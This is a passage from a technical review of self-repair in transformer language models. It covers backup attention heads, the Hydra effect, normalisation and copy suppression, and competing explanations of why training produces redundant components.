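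The minimality test asks whether every head *v* in the circuit does something. To pass, there must be some set *K* of other heads for which

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

is large. Every head passed, in the sense of making a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some only just. With the name movers and the negative heads removed, taking out one of the weaker backups lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The strongest backup made a difference of 0.42.

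Since the researcher chooses *K*, a head can pass this test even if it is useful only after other heads have been removed. In the example with two identical circuits, the pair counts as minimal because each circuit is essential once the other is removed, although a complexity theorist would say that the pair is about twice as large as it needs to be.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023, while trying to automate ablation studies, McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Google DeepMind model about 60 times larger than the small GPT-2 model in which Wang and colleagues had seen it on a single task. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation in GPT-2 came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but the larger model had been trained without dropout.

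They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as one that names the baseball player Honus Wagner and asks for his sport. For each prompt, they measured the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on the logit of its top answer. They then resample-ablated one layer at a time at the last token position, using 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effects of all later layers again. The sum of the changes in those later layers is the total compensation for the ablated layer.

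In the examples McGrath and colleagues show in detail, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they concede that the name isn't quite accurate, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the total effect usually falls. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit in the intact model, which they call "erasure", and lowered it less after the ablation.

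A toy model in the study shows how these two responses differ. Suppose one part of a model writes *x* and a second part responds to it. The second part might write nothing while the first is working, and write *x* itself when the first is missing. Or it might write −*x* to cancel the first part, and nothing once the first is gone. Removing the first part leaves the output unchanged in both cases, at *x* in the first case and zero in the second, but only the first case involves a backup. McGrath and colleagues could tell the two apart in the real model because they had measured each layer's contribution both before and after the ablation.

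They measured the overall size of the effect by plotting compensation against the ablated layer's original contribution, with one point per prompt, and fitting a line. The slope is the share that later layers restore. It was about 70% in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, so removing a layer that had added 1.0 to the answer's logit lowered the logit by about 0.3. The slope was below one for every attention layer after layer 13, so the repair was incomplete on average.

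The line fit the prompts best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. One could therefore predict the amount of compensation on a given prompt quite accurately from how much layer 23 had been contributing, but this doesn't mean that later layers restored 92% of what was lost.

McGrath and colleagues also measured the responses of attention and MLP layers separately. When they ablated early layers, later attention layers accounted for more of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response predicted the compensation considerably better, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. The compensation at layer 23 was the most regular in the study, yet almost none of it came from another attention layer taking over. The Hydra image therefore fits some of the earlier ablations but not the one at layer 23.

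The study has other limits. An attention layer contains many heads, so removing all of them at once is a drastic intervention, and the results don't show which heads respond or whether the same ones respond for different facts. The prompts are also all of one kind, and McGrath and colleagues left open how often the effect occurs across a model's training data.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied that question in 2024. They ablated one attention head at a time in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and measured the effect on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, they used a million tokens from the Pile, its training dataset.

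For many heads, especially in later layers, removing the head harmed the model's predictions less on average than its direct effect would suggest. This held across model families and sizes, so self-repair is not limited to sentences about Mary and John or to factual prompts. It even occurred for heads in Pythia-1B's last layer, which have no later attention or MLP layer to compensate for them. A spare head cannot explain those cases, which Rushing and Nanda attribute to the final normalisation.

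Repair was also incomplete on average, so ablating a repaired head usually left a small but noticeable drop in the logit. Rushing and Nanda find this reassuring for people looking for task circuits, because a few heads matter much more than the rest, and an important head will usually still look important even if repair makes its measured effect too small.

They had suspected that some of the irregularity in the Hydra study came from ablating whole layers, but ablating single heads did not give cleaner results. In Pythia-410M, they plotted individual heads over 5,000 tokens. On average, the model clearly compensated for the loss of two late heads, but the amount of repair varied enormously between tokens. For two other heads, there was no clear relation between the head's contribution and the effect of removing it. One of these had large direct effects, which may mean that the rest of the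 model made up for nearly all of its contribution.

A rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is therefore false of individual heads or tokens, even if the average is near that figure. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. The irregularity also fits poorly with the idea of spare parts. We would expect a dedicated backup to work fairly reliably, but the compensation even overshoots on some tokens.

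Some heads may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. They suggest this may be because the model needs these basic operations on every kind of text. But previous token heads mainly supply information to other heads, and the measure of self-repair does not cover that effect.

The minimality tests on GPT-2 small offer some support. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from their circuit, a logit difference of 2.11 remained. Removing just the two previous token heads left 1.31, removing four induction heads left 0.97, and removing the four S-inhibition heads left 0.24. They had already knocked out everything outside the circuit, so heads there could not compensate. Within the circuit, though, the final copying step has far more redundancy than the steps before it.

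### Replications in 2026

The most detailed recent replication, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the task with the two names and studied GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2 model), the Pythia and OPT families, and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, it ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and measured how much of the compensation came from each source.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest of these heads led to 0.97 logits of compensation. Just over half of this, 0.51 logits, came from other heads and MLP layers that began to contribute more. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the right name and now suppressed it less, and the remaining 0.14 or so came from the final normalisation. With twenty or more heads removed, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much as the reduced suppression did.

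The effect also appears when heads are damaged instead of removed. In Pythia-410M, the researchers rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers with a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

The comparison across model sizes is the most important new result. To make the models comparable, the researchers adjusted the ablations until each removed roughly 0.8 logits, then tested the models on 2,000 new prompts. To measure how much the backup heads mattered, they repeated the ablation while holding the main responding heads at their normal output. All figures below are in logits, and a negative drop means the model improved.

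| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop with backup heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the full loss, the 2.8B model slightly under half of it, and the two largest about a third. If this pattern is general, larger transformers recover less after losing a component than results from GPT-2 small suggest.

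However, the last column shows that larger models still have backup heads. In the 12B model, holding the responding heads fixed increased the damage by about 50%. More heads also responded in the 12B model, where 34 accounted for most of the positive response, compared with one in the 1B model. The researchers suggest that with so many heads responding, some of their changes may partly cancel others, but they haven't tested this.

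It is too early to conclude that repair generally declines with size, because the comparison covers only one task and one trained model of each size. The reported uncertainty reflects variation between prompts, not between training runs. The figure also depends heavily on the experiment. A Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters restored about 70% in its middle layers in a study that removed whole layers on factual prompts, while Pythia-6.9B restored about a third here, in a study that removed selected heads on sentences with two names.

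Gong and colleagues extended their search for backups to eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from six architecture families. In all eight, adding the heads they found made a task circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads. This is encouraging, but random heads are an easy baseline to beat because most heads have little to do with any given task. Ahmad and colleagues also found compensation in four instruction-tuned models, though they attribute it to components that were already opposing the signal before the ablation.

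These recent replications tested older models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four instruction-tuned models, came out in 2024, and GPT-2 and Pythia are older. The evidence doesn't show how much self-repair occurs in the far larger models that companies released in 2025 and 2026.

### From backup heads to wasted parameters

Nobody disables attention heads while a model is in ordinary use, so the ability to survive their loss never improves an answer, yet it takes up weights that the model could use for something else. For this reason, McGrath and colleagues observe that this ability, the Hydra effect, "appears to be a waste of parameters", but they conjecture that it might be useful during training.

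A single unneeded component would refute the strongest version of the minimal-circuit claim. A true backup head in GPT-2 small would be such a component, because it matters only when another head fails. This would refute the claim even though repair is partial or irregular.

The argument depends on the backup heads having no other job. Wang and colleagues doubted this from the start, saying in a footnote that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts and that redundancy is more likely to appear when one looks at a narrow slice of what a model does. A head that is nearly idle on sentences about Mary and John may be needed for other text. The ablations show that GPT-2 small can manage without its name movers on those sentences, but not that it could manage without the backups on everything else.

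The view also assumes that the compensating parts are idle until something fails. That seems roughly true of several of the backup name movers, which contributed only slightly before the knockout. But the MLP layers that responded when McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 don't seem to have been idle. They had been lowering the answer's logit in the intact model, so deleting them would have changed the model's output.

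## The view that repair is a by-product of ordinary computation

In a model trained without dropout, every component is present at every training step, so training never directly rewards the model for coping with a missing one. These models still compensate when researchers remove a component. On the by-product view, the components that compensate all have ordinary functions in the intact model, and they compensate because the removal changes the inputs to those functions.

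Rushing and Nanda first assumed the opposite, that self-repair was purposeful, but became more cautious as they learned how some of it worked. They point out that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text could produce. Training does not select for sensible behavior in such a state, so some apparent repair may just be an odd reaction to it.

### Repair through normalisation

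The simplest mechanism involves only the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, this factor shrinks and every logit grows in proportion.

Take a head in the last layer of a model whose attention heads and MLP layer work side by side, so that only the normalisation comes after the head. Let *r* be the final stream, *w* the stored vector for the right answer, and S and S′ the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. If the ablation changes the head's output by ΔH, then

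logit before = *w* · *r* / S

logit after = *w* · (*r* + ΔH) / S′

Here *w* · *r* is S times the original logit. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the original factor S, so *w* · ΔH is S times ΔDE. Substituting both into the second line and subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the stream keeps its length, S/S′ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE, so there is no repair. If the stream shrinks, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term raises the logit, provided the logit was already positive. The second term makes the loss slightly larger, but a head's direct effect is usually much smaller than the whole logit, so the first term matters more.

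Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the direct effect removed, although no other component has changed its output.

With these numbers, a ratio above about 1.034 would make the logit rise. When Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been adding to it. In that model, only the normalisation could have caused the rise. Zero-ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.05.

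Ablation usually shrinks the stream because the components of a model tend to agree with one another. Call the head's output *h* and the rest of the stream *u*. The squared length of the whole stream is

|*u* + *h*|² = |*u*|² + 2 *u* · *h* + |*h*|²

Zero ablation removes the last two terms, so the stream gets shorter unless *h* points strongly against everything else. Resample ablation replaces *h* with another output of the same head, perhaps of similar length, which roughly restores |*h*|². It usually doesn't restore 2 *u* · *h*, because an output from unrelated text generally won't line up with the rest of this stream. The lost 2 *u* · *h* is likely to be large when the head strongly raises the right token's logit, since other components are probably raising it too.

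Rushing and Nanda checked this with one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

This is a crude kind of repair. Multiplying every logit by 1.02 widens every gap between logits by 2%, so a lead of 10 grows to 10.2 and tied tokens stay tied. The model becomes slightly more confident in whatever it already favoured, but it doesn't recover any of the information the head supplied.

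To estimate the size of the effect, Rushing and Nanda took each head's total self-repair and subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers. They attributed the remainder to normalisation. On the tokens where each head mattered most, the remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect, across many layers and models.

They warn against treating the 30% as precise. Normalisation often restores more than the head had contributed, and they capped each token's percentage at 100. The 30% average could therefore partly mean that normalisation restores everything on 30% of tokens and much less on the others. The more recent study of GPT-2 XL, which measured a slightly different quantity, attributed about 14% of the total compensation to normalisation.

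In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues published an audit that attributed a much smaller share of the change to normalisation, at most 4.5%. They had altered the one or two neurons that carry more than half of a model's judgement about whether a statement is true, and measured how individual later components responded. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally contributed −1.42 to the correct verdict on true statements, but contributed +1.22 after the strongest intervention. Normalisation can't reverse the sign of a contribution because it can only multiply it by a positive number. They calculated that it accounted for 4.0% of this neuron's change, and for at most 4.5% across the three neurons they examined. Both figures came from exaggerated interventions. When they kept to values that occur naturally, the highest figure was 0.6%.

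Rushing and Nanda's 30% comes from rescaling the entire logit, whereas the 4.5% comes from rescaling one neuron's contribution. In the example above, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only changes a neuron's contribution from −0.4 to −0.408. Both figures could therefore be correct, even for the same experiment.

Ahmad and colleagues also used a different intervention. They replaced a signal with its opposite, sometimes in exaggerated form, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream and in several cases increased it. They say their audit does not apply to experiments that delete a component, where they accept that the normalisation effect is real. The audit is good evidence that normalisation doesn't explain how these neurons respond, but it gives no reason to lower Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ablated heads.

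### Copy suppression

The repair that comes from normalisation is clearly a by-product of ordinary computation, but most of the compensation comes from components that change their output. The best understood of these are the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out what one of them does on ordinary text.

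Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word, because words that have occurred once in a text are more likely to occur again. The negative head attends to earlier tokens that the model is currently predicting, so it attends to "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

McDougall and colleagues checked both steps in the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. In a simplified setting where the residual stream contains only the prediction of a single token, the head matches that prediction most strongly with the same token for 96% of the vocabulary. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text remained.

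The head is useful in the intact model because it lowers average loss and reduces overconfidence, which most other heads increase.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream, and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. When researchers ablate the name movers, the logit of "Mary" falls, but the stream also no longer contains a strong prediction of "Mary" for the negative heads to suppress. They therefore suppress it much less, which raises the logit again.

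To measure how much this contributes, McDougall and colleagues compared every later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, *x*, with its contribution afterwards, *y*. A component's share of the repair is

(*y* − *x*) / (the sum of *y* − *x* over all later components)

By this measure, the two negative heads account for 39% of the repair. A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as much as one that goes from 0 to 1, although only the second has started to help.

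The same mechanism makes the negative head in layer 11 compensate for the one in layer 10. Once the layer 10 head has lowered a prediction, the layer 11 head has less to suppress, so ablating the layer 10 head makes the layer 11 head suppress more. McDougall and colleagues found that up to half of the layer 10 head's indirect effect on the loss passes through the layer 11 head. After the ablation, the layer 11 head applies the same rule as before to a residual stream in which the prediction is stronger, though it looks like a backup head taking over.

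It is still unclear why training produces negative heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that these heads may reduce overconfidence or correct naive copying by earlier heads. They may also counteract GPT-2's tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because the model uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens. All three explanations are speculative, but none involves repair.

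The 39% figure also comes from one small model on one narrow task. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) also reports copy suppression heads with weaker effects in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On the task with two names, the Llama-2 models had no clear division between heads that favour the right name and heads that oppose it. Copy suppression may therefore explain much less of the repair in larger models, at least on this task.

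### Erasure neurons

MLP layers can produce repair in a similar way. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds *x* to a logit, and this causes a later one to add −0.7*x*, for a total of 0.3*x*. Zero-ablating the early component may also stop the later one from writing to the logit. The logit then falls by only 0.3*x*, although the ablated component had a direct effect of *x*. The formula counts the 0.7*x* difference as self-repair, but the later component has only stopped subtracting.

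Rushing and Nanda call this loss of erasure "anti-erasure". It requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. If some third component caused both contributions, the −0.7*x* would remain after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full *x*. Finding two components with opposite effects is therefore not enough to show that anti-erasure would occur.

McGrath and colleagues had seen erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They first ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit even before the ablation, so the erasure would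 not show in the layer's total effect.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama-7B, they found that on over 40% of the tokens they examined, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Most of the top repairing neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models were erasure neurons, but in Llama-7B only the top one was, on average.

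Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly respond, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel out. Adding up only the most helpful neurons can give more than 100% of the head's direct effect, because other neurons make the prediction worse at the same time.

The responsible neurons also differ between prompts. For the head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda identified the ten neurons that repaired most on each of the tokens where repair was greatest. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of these tokens. This makes more sense if different neurons suppress different groups of tokens as part of their normal work, and is hard to reconcile with a dedicated set of neurons that compensates whenever the head fails. Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection with "suppression neurons", which other researchers had found to lower the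 probabilities of related tokens, but they do not establish what the neurons in their own experiments normally do.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue, based on a separate experiment, that compensation in general is the release of opposition that was already present.

### Cancelling between adjacent layers

If repair often comes from the loss of cancelling, models should cancel their own output even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that many do. They compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector from the next layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

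Over about 100,000 tokens, the average similarity for adjacent layers was around −0.2. It should be zero or positive if layers only added new information or reinforced what was there. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues tested: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

A similarity of −0.2 means that if two layers write vectors of equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. This is much further from zero than chance would produce, since two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model.

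This opposition develops gradually during pretraining, and weight decay doesn't remove it. Patrawala and colleagues examined versions of OLMo 7B saved at different stages of training. They found no consistent opposition 5% of the way through. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, it had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. The same happened in two OLMo 2 models.

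Two layers' outputs might oppose each other because one layer responds to the other, or because both respond to something earlier. To distinguish these explanations, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's contribution the next layer received, from none to twice the normal amount. The more it received, the more strongly its output opposed that contribution, and the relationship was nearly linear.

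When Patrawala and colleagues removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing vector, most clearly in the early layers. This looks like self-repair, because the loss of cancelling would by itself bring the similarity only to zero. One possible reason is that both layers can derive some of the same information from earlier in the model, and the second normally subtracts what the first already supplied. The researchers caution that removing a contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that the compensation may be unrelated to the cancelling they observed.

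They also tested whether a layer cancels all of the previous layer's output or only parts of it. They calculated how the layer's output would change after a small change to its input in each of the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest. In many of these directions, the layer responded to a change of 1 with a change of about −1, which cancels it completely. In others it responded with about +0.5, which reinforces it. Adjacent layers that did not oppose each other mostly showed responses near zero.

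Ablation can be misleading in the directions with a response of −1. If a researcher removes a small part of what the first layer writes in such a direction, the second layer subtracts that much less, and the residual stream after the second layer is the same as before. The repair is complete when measured by the effect on later layers, even though neither layer is a backup for the other.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the first layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. Their example is the token "202" in the number "1,808,202". One layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might use the surrounding digits to remove the wrong ones. This fits their finding that cancelling is more common on digits and punctuation than on words such as "sustainability", and increases with the length of the preceding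 text. They did not test the hypothesis directly.

These results make the by-product view more plausible because they show cancelling in undisturbed models on nearly every token. But they don't explain the best-known cases of repair. GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern. Rushing and Nanda found repair mostly in later layers, while the cancelling is strongest before those layers. And two vectors can oppose each other in the residual stream without having opposite effects on the answer's logit.

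### The repair that is left over

A serious objection to this view is that losing suppression can bring a component's negative contribution back to zero, but it can't make a component that was doing almost nothing start to help. Several of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small go from contributing almost nothing to helping. Copy suppression accounts for only 39% of the later components' compensation for the name movers. In GPT-2 XL, just over half of the compensation came from heads and MLP layers that began to contribute more.

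A defender of the by-product view can reply that something in the undisturbed model suppresses the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues compared the weights of the name movers with those of later heads and found that when the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers removes this influence, so the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

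Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model might work this way because of what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running prediction of the next token, and many components act to reduce its remaining error. For example, several heads in different layers may be able to copy a name. The first to receive the signal that a name is needed copies it, and its output probably also signals that the name has been copied, so later heads do little. Ablating the first head leaves the signal that a name is needed in the stream, and a later head copies the name instead.

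Rushing and Nanda offer some preliminary evidence. On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation, so copying names seems to be part of what they ordinarily do. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to copy names on the original task too. In GPT-2 Medium, the more of a head's own output was added to its input, the more its direct effect fell, as one would expect if the output also indicates that the head's task is complete.

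But this evidence is thin. Not all heads reduce their output in this way, and some increase it. Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads and previous token heads are not repaired also counts against the hypothesis, at least as an account of every head. They say their results do not show that all self-repair is a by-product.

The explanation of the backup heads also has a gap. If the prediction of "Mary" holds them back, removing that prediction from the name movers' output should release them. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the output that points towards "Mary", and most backup heads hardly changed. The signal that controls them must be somewhere in the rest of the output, but the researchers did not identify it.

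GPT-2 small has several heads that can copy a name, although one would be enough for the indirect object identification task. The by-product view explains why the later ones become active after an ablation without assuming that they exist to serve as backups. It does not explain why training gave several heads the same ability.

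## The view that training favours what is easy to learn or robust

A preference for small circuits does not explain why a model would have several heads with the same ability. This redundancy would be less surprising if training favoured solutions that gradient descent can reach easily, or that still work when something disturbs them. Researchers have suggested several explanations of this kind, most of them tentative, and more than one could be right.

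### Learning several partial solutions

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a summer 2023 research programme, starts from the fact that each gradient descent update follows the slope of the loss on the current batch of data. Training therefore tends to make whatever change lowers the loss right away. Once a partial solution exists, adding to it is easier than replacing it with something simpler.

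The post compares two solutions that reach the same loss. One consists of two circuits, each of which needs ten correct parameters and lowers the loss by itself. The other is a single circuit that needs only fifteen correct parameters but can't be learned in stages. If a random guess gets each parameter right half the time, finding ten correct parameters takes about 1,000 guesses. Finding both small circuits then takes about 2,000, while finding all fifteen parameters at once takes about 33,000. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, so these numbers only illustrate how training could favour the larger solution. A prior that halved the weight for every extra parameter would instead make the smaller solution 32 times as probable.

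If this is right, a network should at least partly learn two ways of solving a task whenever both are about equally hard to learn. The researchers tested this on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a small pattern of about equal complexity. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so a network could classify the images by either. The network learned both at similar rates, in separate modules whose outputs add up in the logits.

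They then changed the trained weights in a direction that preserved one module and disabled the other. They had expected some such direction to leave the loss unchanged. Instead, the whole network's loss rose noticeably, though it stayed about ten times lower than the disabled module's loss.

A calculation in the post shows why. Suppose each module is certain of the label on 90% of images and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and the two modules guess on mostly different images. One module alone is right on 91% of images, with an average loss of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. With both modules, the network guesses only on the 1% of images where both would guess, and its average loss is about 0.023. The second module therefore cuts the loss by a factor of ten even though the first already works well, so gradient descent will keep building it. Neither module is really redundant, because each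 recognises images on which the other can only guess.

The second experiment used a small network that learned modular addition by the method described earlier, in which each logit is a sum of cosines with different frequencies. Each frequency works as a separate circuit for the same problem, but one frequency alone barely separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong answer. In addition modulo 113, for instance, the cosine is 1 for the right answer and about 0.998 for that wrong one. Several frequencies together give a clearer margin, because a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another.

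These circuits tended to form one after another, as the post predicts. But pairs or triples often formed at or very near the same time, which would be unlikely if training simply made one easy improvement after another. The researchers think a more detailed analysis of the loss around the solution might explain this, but they haven't done one.

Both experiments used small networks, and one used a task designed to have two solutions. The post also has no formula for how easy a circuit is to learn, so it is hard to predict which circuits training will find. A more important gap is that the modules in these networks all work at the same time. The low-hanging fruit prior could explain why GPT-2 small learned several heads that copy names, since each may have lowered the loss a little when it developed, but not why some of those heads contribute so little until researchers remove the others.

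### Heads that respond to their own output

The iterative inference hypothesis might fill this gap, because under it later heads would normally do little once an earlier head has signalled that the task is done. Gradient descent could plausibly produce such a model step by step, since a head in almost any layer can lower the loss by improving the running prediction.

The output of one layer 21 head in GPT-2 Medium may contain such a signal. When Rushing and Nanda added one, three and five times that output to the residual stream that the head reads, the head's direct effect fell in proportion. They call such heads "self-repressing".

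Other heads, called "self-reinforcing", contribute more instead. They are hard to explain under the hypothesis, because a head should not do more of a task that is already finished. Some heads show a mixture of the two responses.

Normalisation alone may explain even the self-repressing heads. A head in GPT-2 reads the residual stream after a normalisation step, so adding a large vector to the stream shrinks everything else that the head reads. The head might then contribute less, regardless of what the added vector represents. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would help test this.

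Rushing and Nanda also discuss evidence against the hypothesis, citing the induction and previous token heads, which don't seem to be repaired, and the S-inhibition heads in the circuit that picks "Mary". The S-inhibition heads are one step in a longer computation, which a model can't easily repeat across many layers. Rushing and Nanda conclude that some tasks may be too basic, too complex or too demanding for several heads to share.

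The low-hanging fruit prior may explain this difference. A head that copies the right name into the answer lowers the loss by itself, whereas an S-inhibition head helps only if other heads supply its input and use its output. Redundancy should therefore be greatest in components that act directly on the answer. Most of the redundancy in the GPT-2 small circuit is indeed in the final copying step, but this is weak support because most studies of self-repair measure only direct effects on the answer and could miss redundancy elsewhere.

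### When tolerating errors counts as simple

A more theoretical argument comes from singular learning theory, which studies models, such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can give the same function. A setting is degenerate if some changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Bayesian learning favours degenerate settings because more of the nearby settings also fit the data, which gives the whole region more probability.

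The theory measures degeneracy by the learning coefficient λ, which is lower for more degenerate settings. Among regions that fit the data equally well, a region's probability is roughly proportional to *n*^(−λ), where *n* is the number of training examples. In simple models, each weight that matters adds ½ to λ and the others add nothing, so the theory assigns higher probability to models that use fewer weights, if they fit equally well.

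But λ depends on how quickly the loss rises when a weight changes, not just on whether it rises. If changing a weight by a small amount ε raises the loss in proportion to ε², that weight adds ½ to λ. If the loss rises in proportion to ε³, the weight adds only ⅓, even though the model still uses it. A computation that tolerates small errors can therefore count as simpler than one that doesn't.

This has been proved for Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a written program. If the machine misreads one ordinary symbol of its program with probability ε each time it reads it, the loss rises at most in proportion to ε². If the program still gives the right output after up to *s* misreadings of that symbol, the loss rises at most in proportion to ε^(*s*+2). A symbol that can take only two values adds at most 1/(*s* + 2) to λ, so tolerating a single misreading lowers the limit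 from ½ to ⅓. With a million training examples, a difference of ⅙ in λ makes the more tolerant program about ten times as probable, if the two programs are equally long and fit the data equally well.

Running a computation three times and taking a majority vote can make a program tolerate errors. The program takes longer to run, and an equivalent circuit would need about three times as many gates. The vote also needs extra instructions, so Bayesian learning won't always favour the tolerant program. But it could, and that would work against any preference for small circuits.

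One conjecture is that neural network training has a similar preference, and backup heads are a suggested example. Nobody yet understands how Bayesian learning relates to gradient descent. A transformer also runs without random errors in its weights. Finally, λ describes the effect of very small changes in the weights, whereas an ablation removes a whole head.

Another difficulty is that self-repair is usually incomplete. If a small change to a head's weights would shift a logit by ε, and later components make up for 70% of this, the logit shifts by 0.3ε. The loss then rises by 0.09 times as much as it would without repair, but still in proportion to ε². The range of weights that work well becomes about three times as wide, which makes this solution more probable. But λ stays the same, so this advantage, unlike the one in the proof, doesn't grow with the amount of data. Repair would lower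 λ only if it were complete for small changes.

Rounding a head's weights is closer than ablating the head to the kind of disturbance the argument is about. When researchers coarsely rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, the model made up for about two-thirds of the lost contribution, which is substantial but short of the complete repair on which the argument depends.

### Dropout and "natural dropout"

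A more direct way to make a network robust is to disturb it during training, as dropout does. In a transformer, dropout usually acts on the output of each attention or MLP layer just before the model adds it to the residual stream. As *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) describes it, each element *u*ᵢ of the output becomes 0 with probability *p* and *u*ᵢ/(1 − *p*) otherwise, which keeps its average the same. If *p* is 0.1, about a tenth of the elements become zero and the others are scaled up by about 11%.

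Dropout is a less obvious cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 small than Wang and colleagues suspected, because it removes scattered elements from the combined output of all the heads in a layer, not a whole head. A network could cope with this by spreading each head's output over many elements, without any backups. Some transformers also apply dropout to individual attention weights, which comes closer to disabling a head because it can stop the head from taking information from a particular word.

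Self-repair can develop without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers at random, and they say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. But dropout could still have given GPT-2 small extra backup heads, and not all of the compensation in the Chinchilla model came from backups.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that something like dropout may also happen naturally. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, a network that can cope with a broken layer would have an advantage. They stress that this "natural dropout" is a conjecture. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as another suggested explanation, but don't develop it.

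Natural dropout would need to happen fairly often, because gradient descent can't prepare a network for failures that haven't occurred. A broken head would raise the loss, and gradient descent might then strengthen other heads that can do the same task. When the first head recovers, the others may keep the ability. The network would then have several heads for one task, although something else would have to explain why the extra heads contribute little after the recovery.

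Dropout may also make one source of repair less common, namely adjacent layers cancelling each other's output. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the architecture of GPT-2 and Phi may explain why their layers don't do this. Phi-3 is based on Llama 2, but like GPT-2 it has dropout after its attention and MLP layers.

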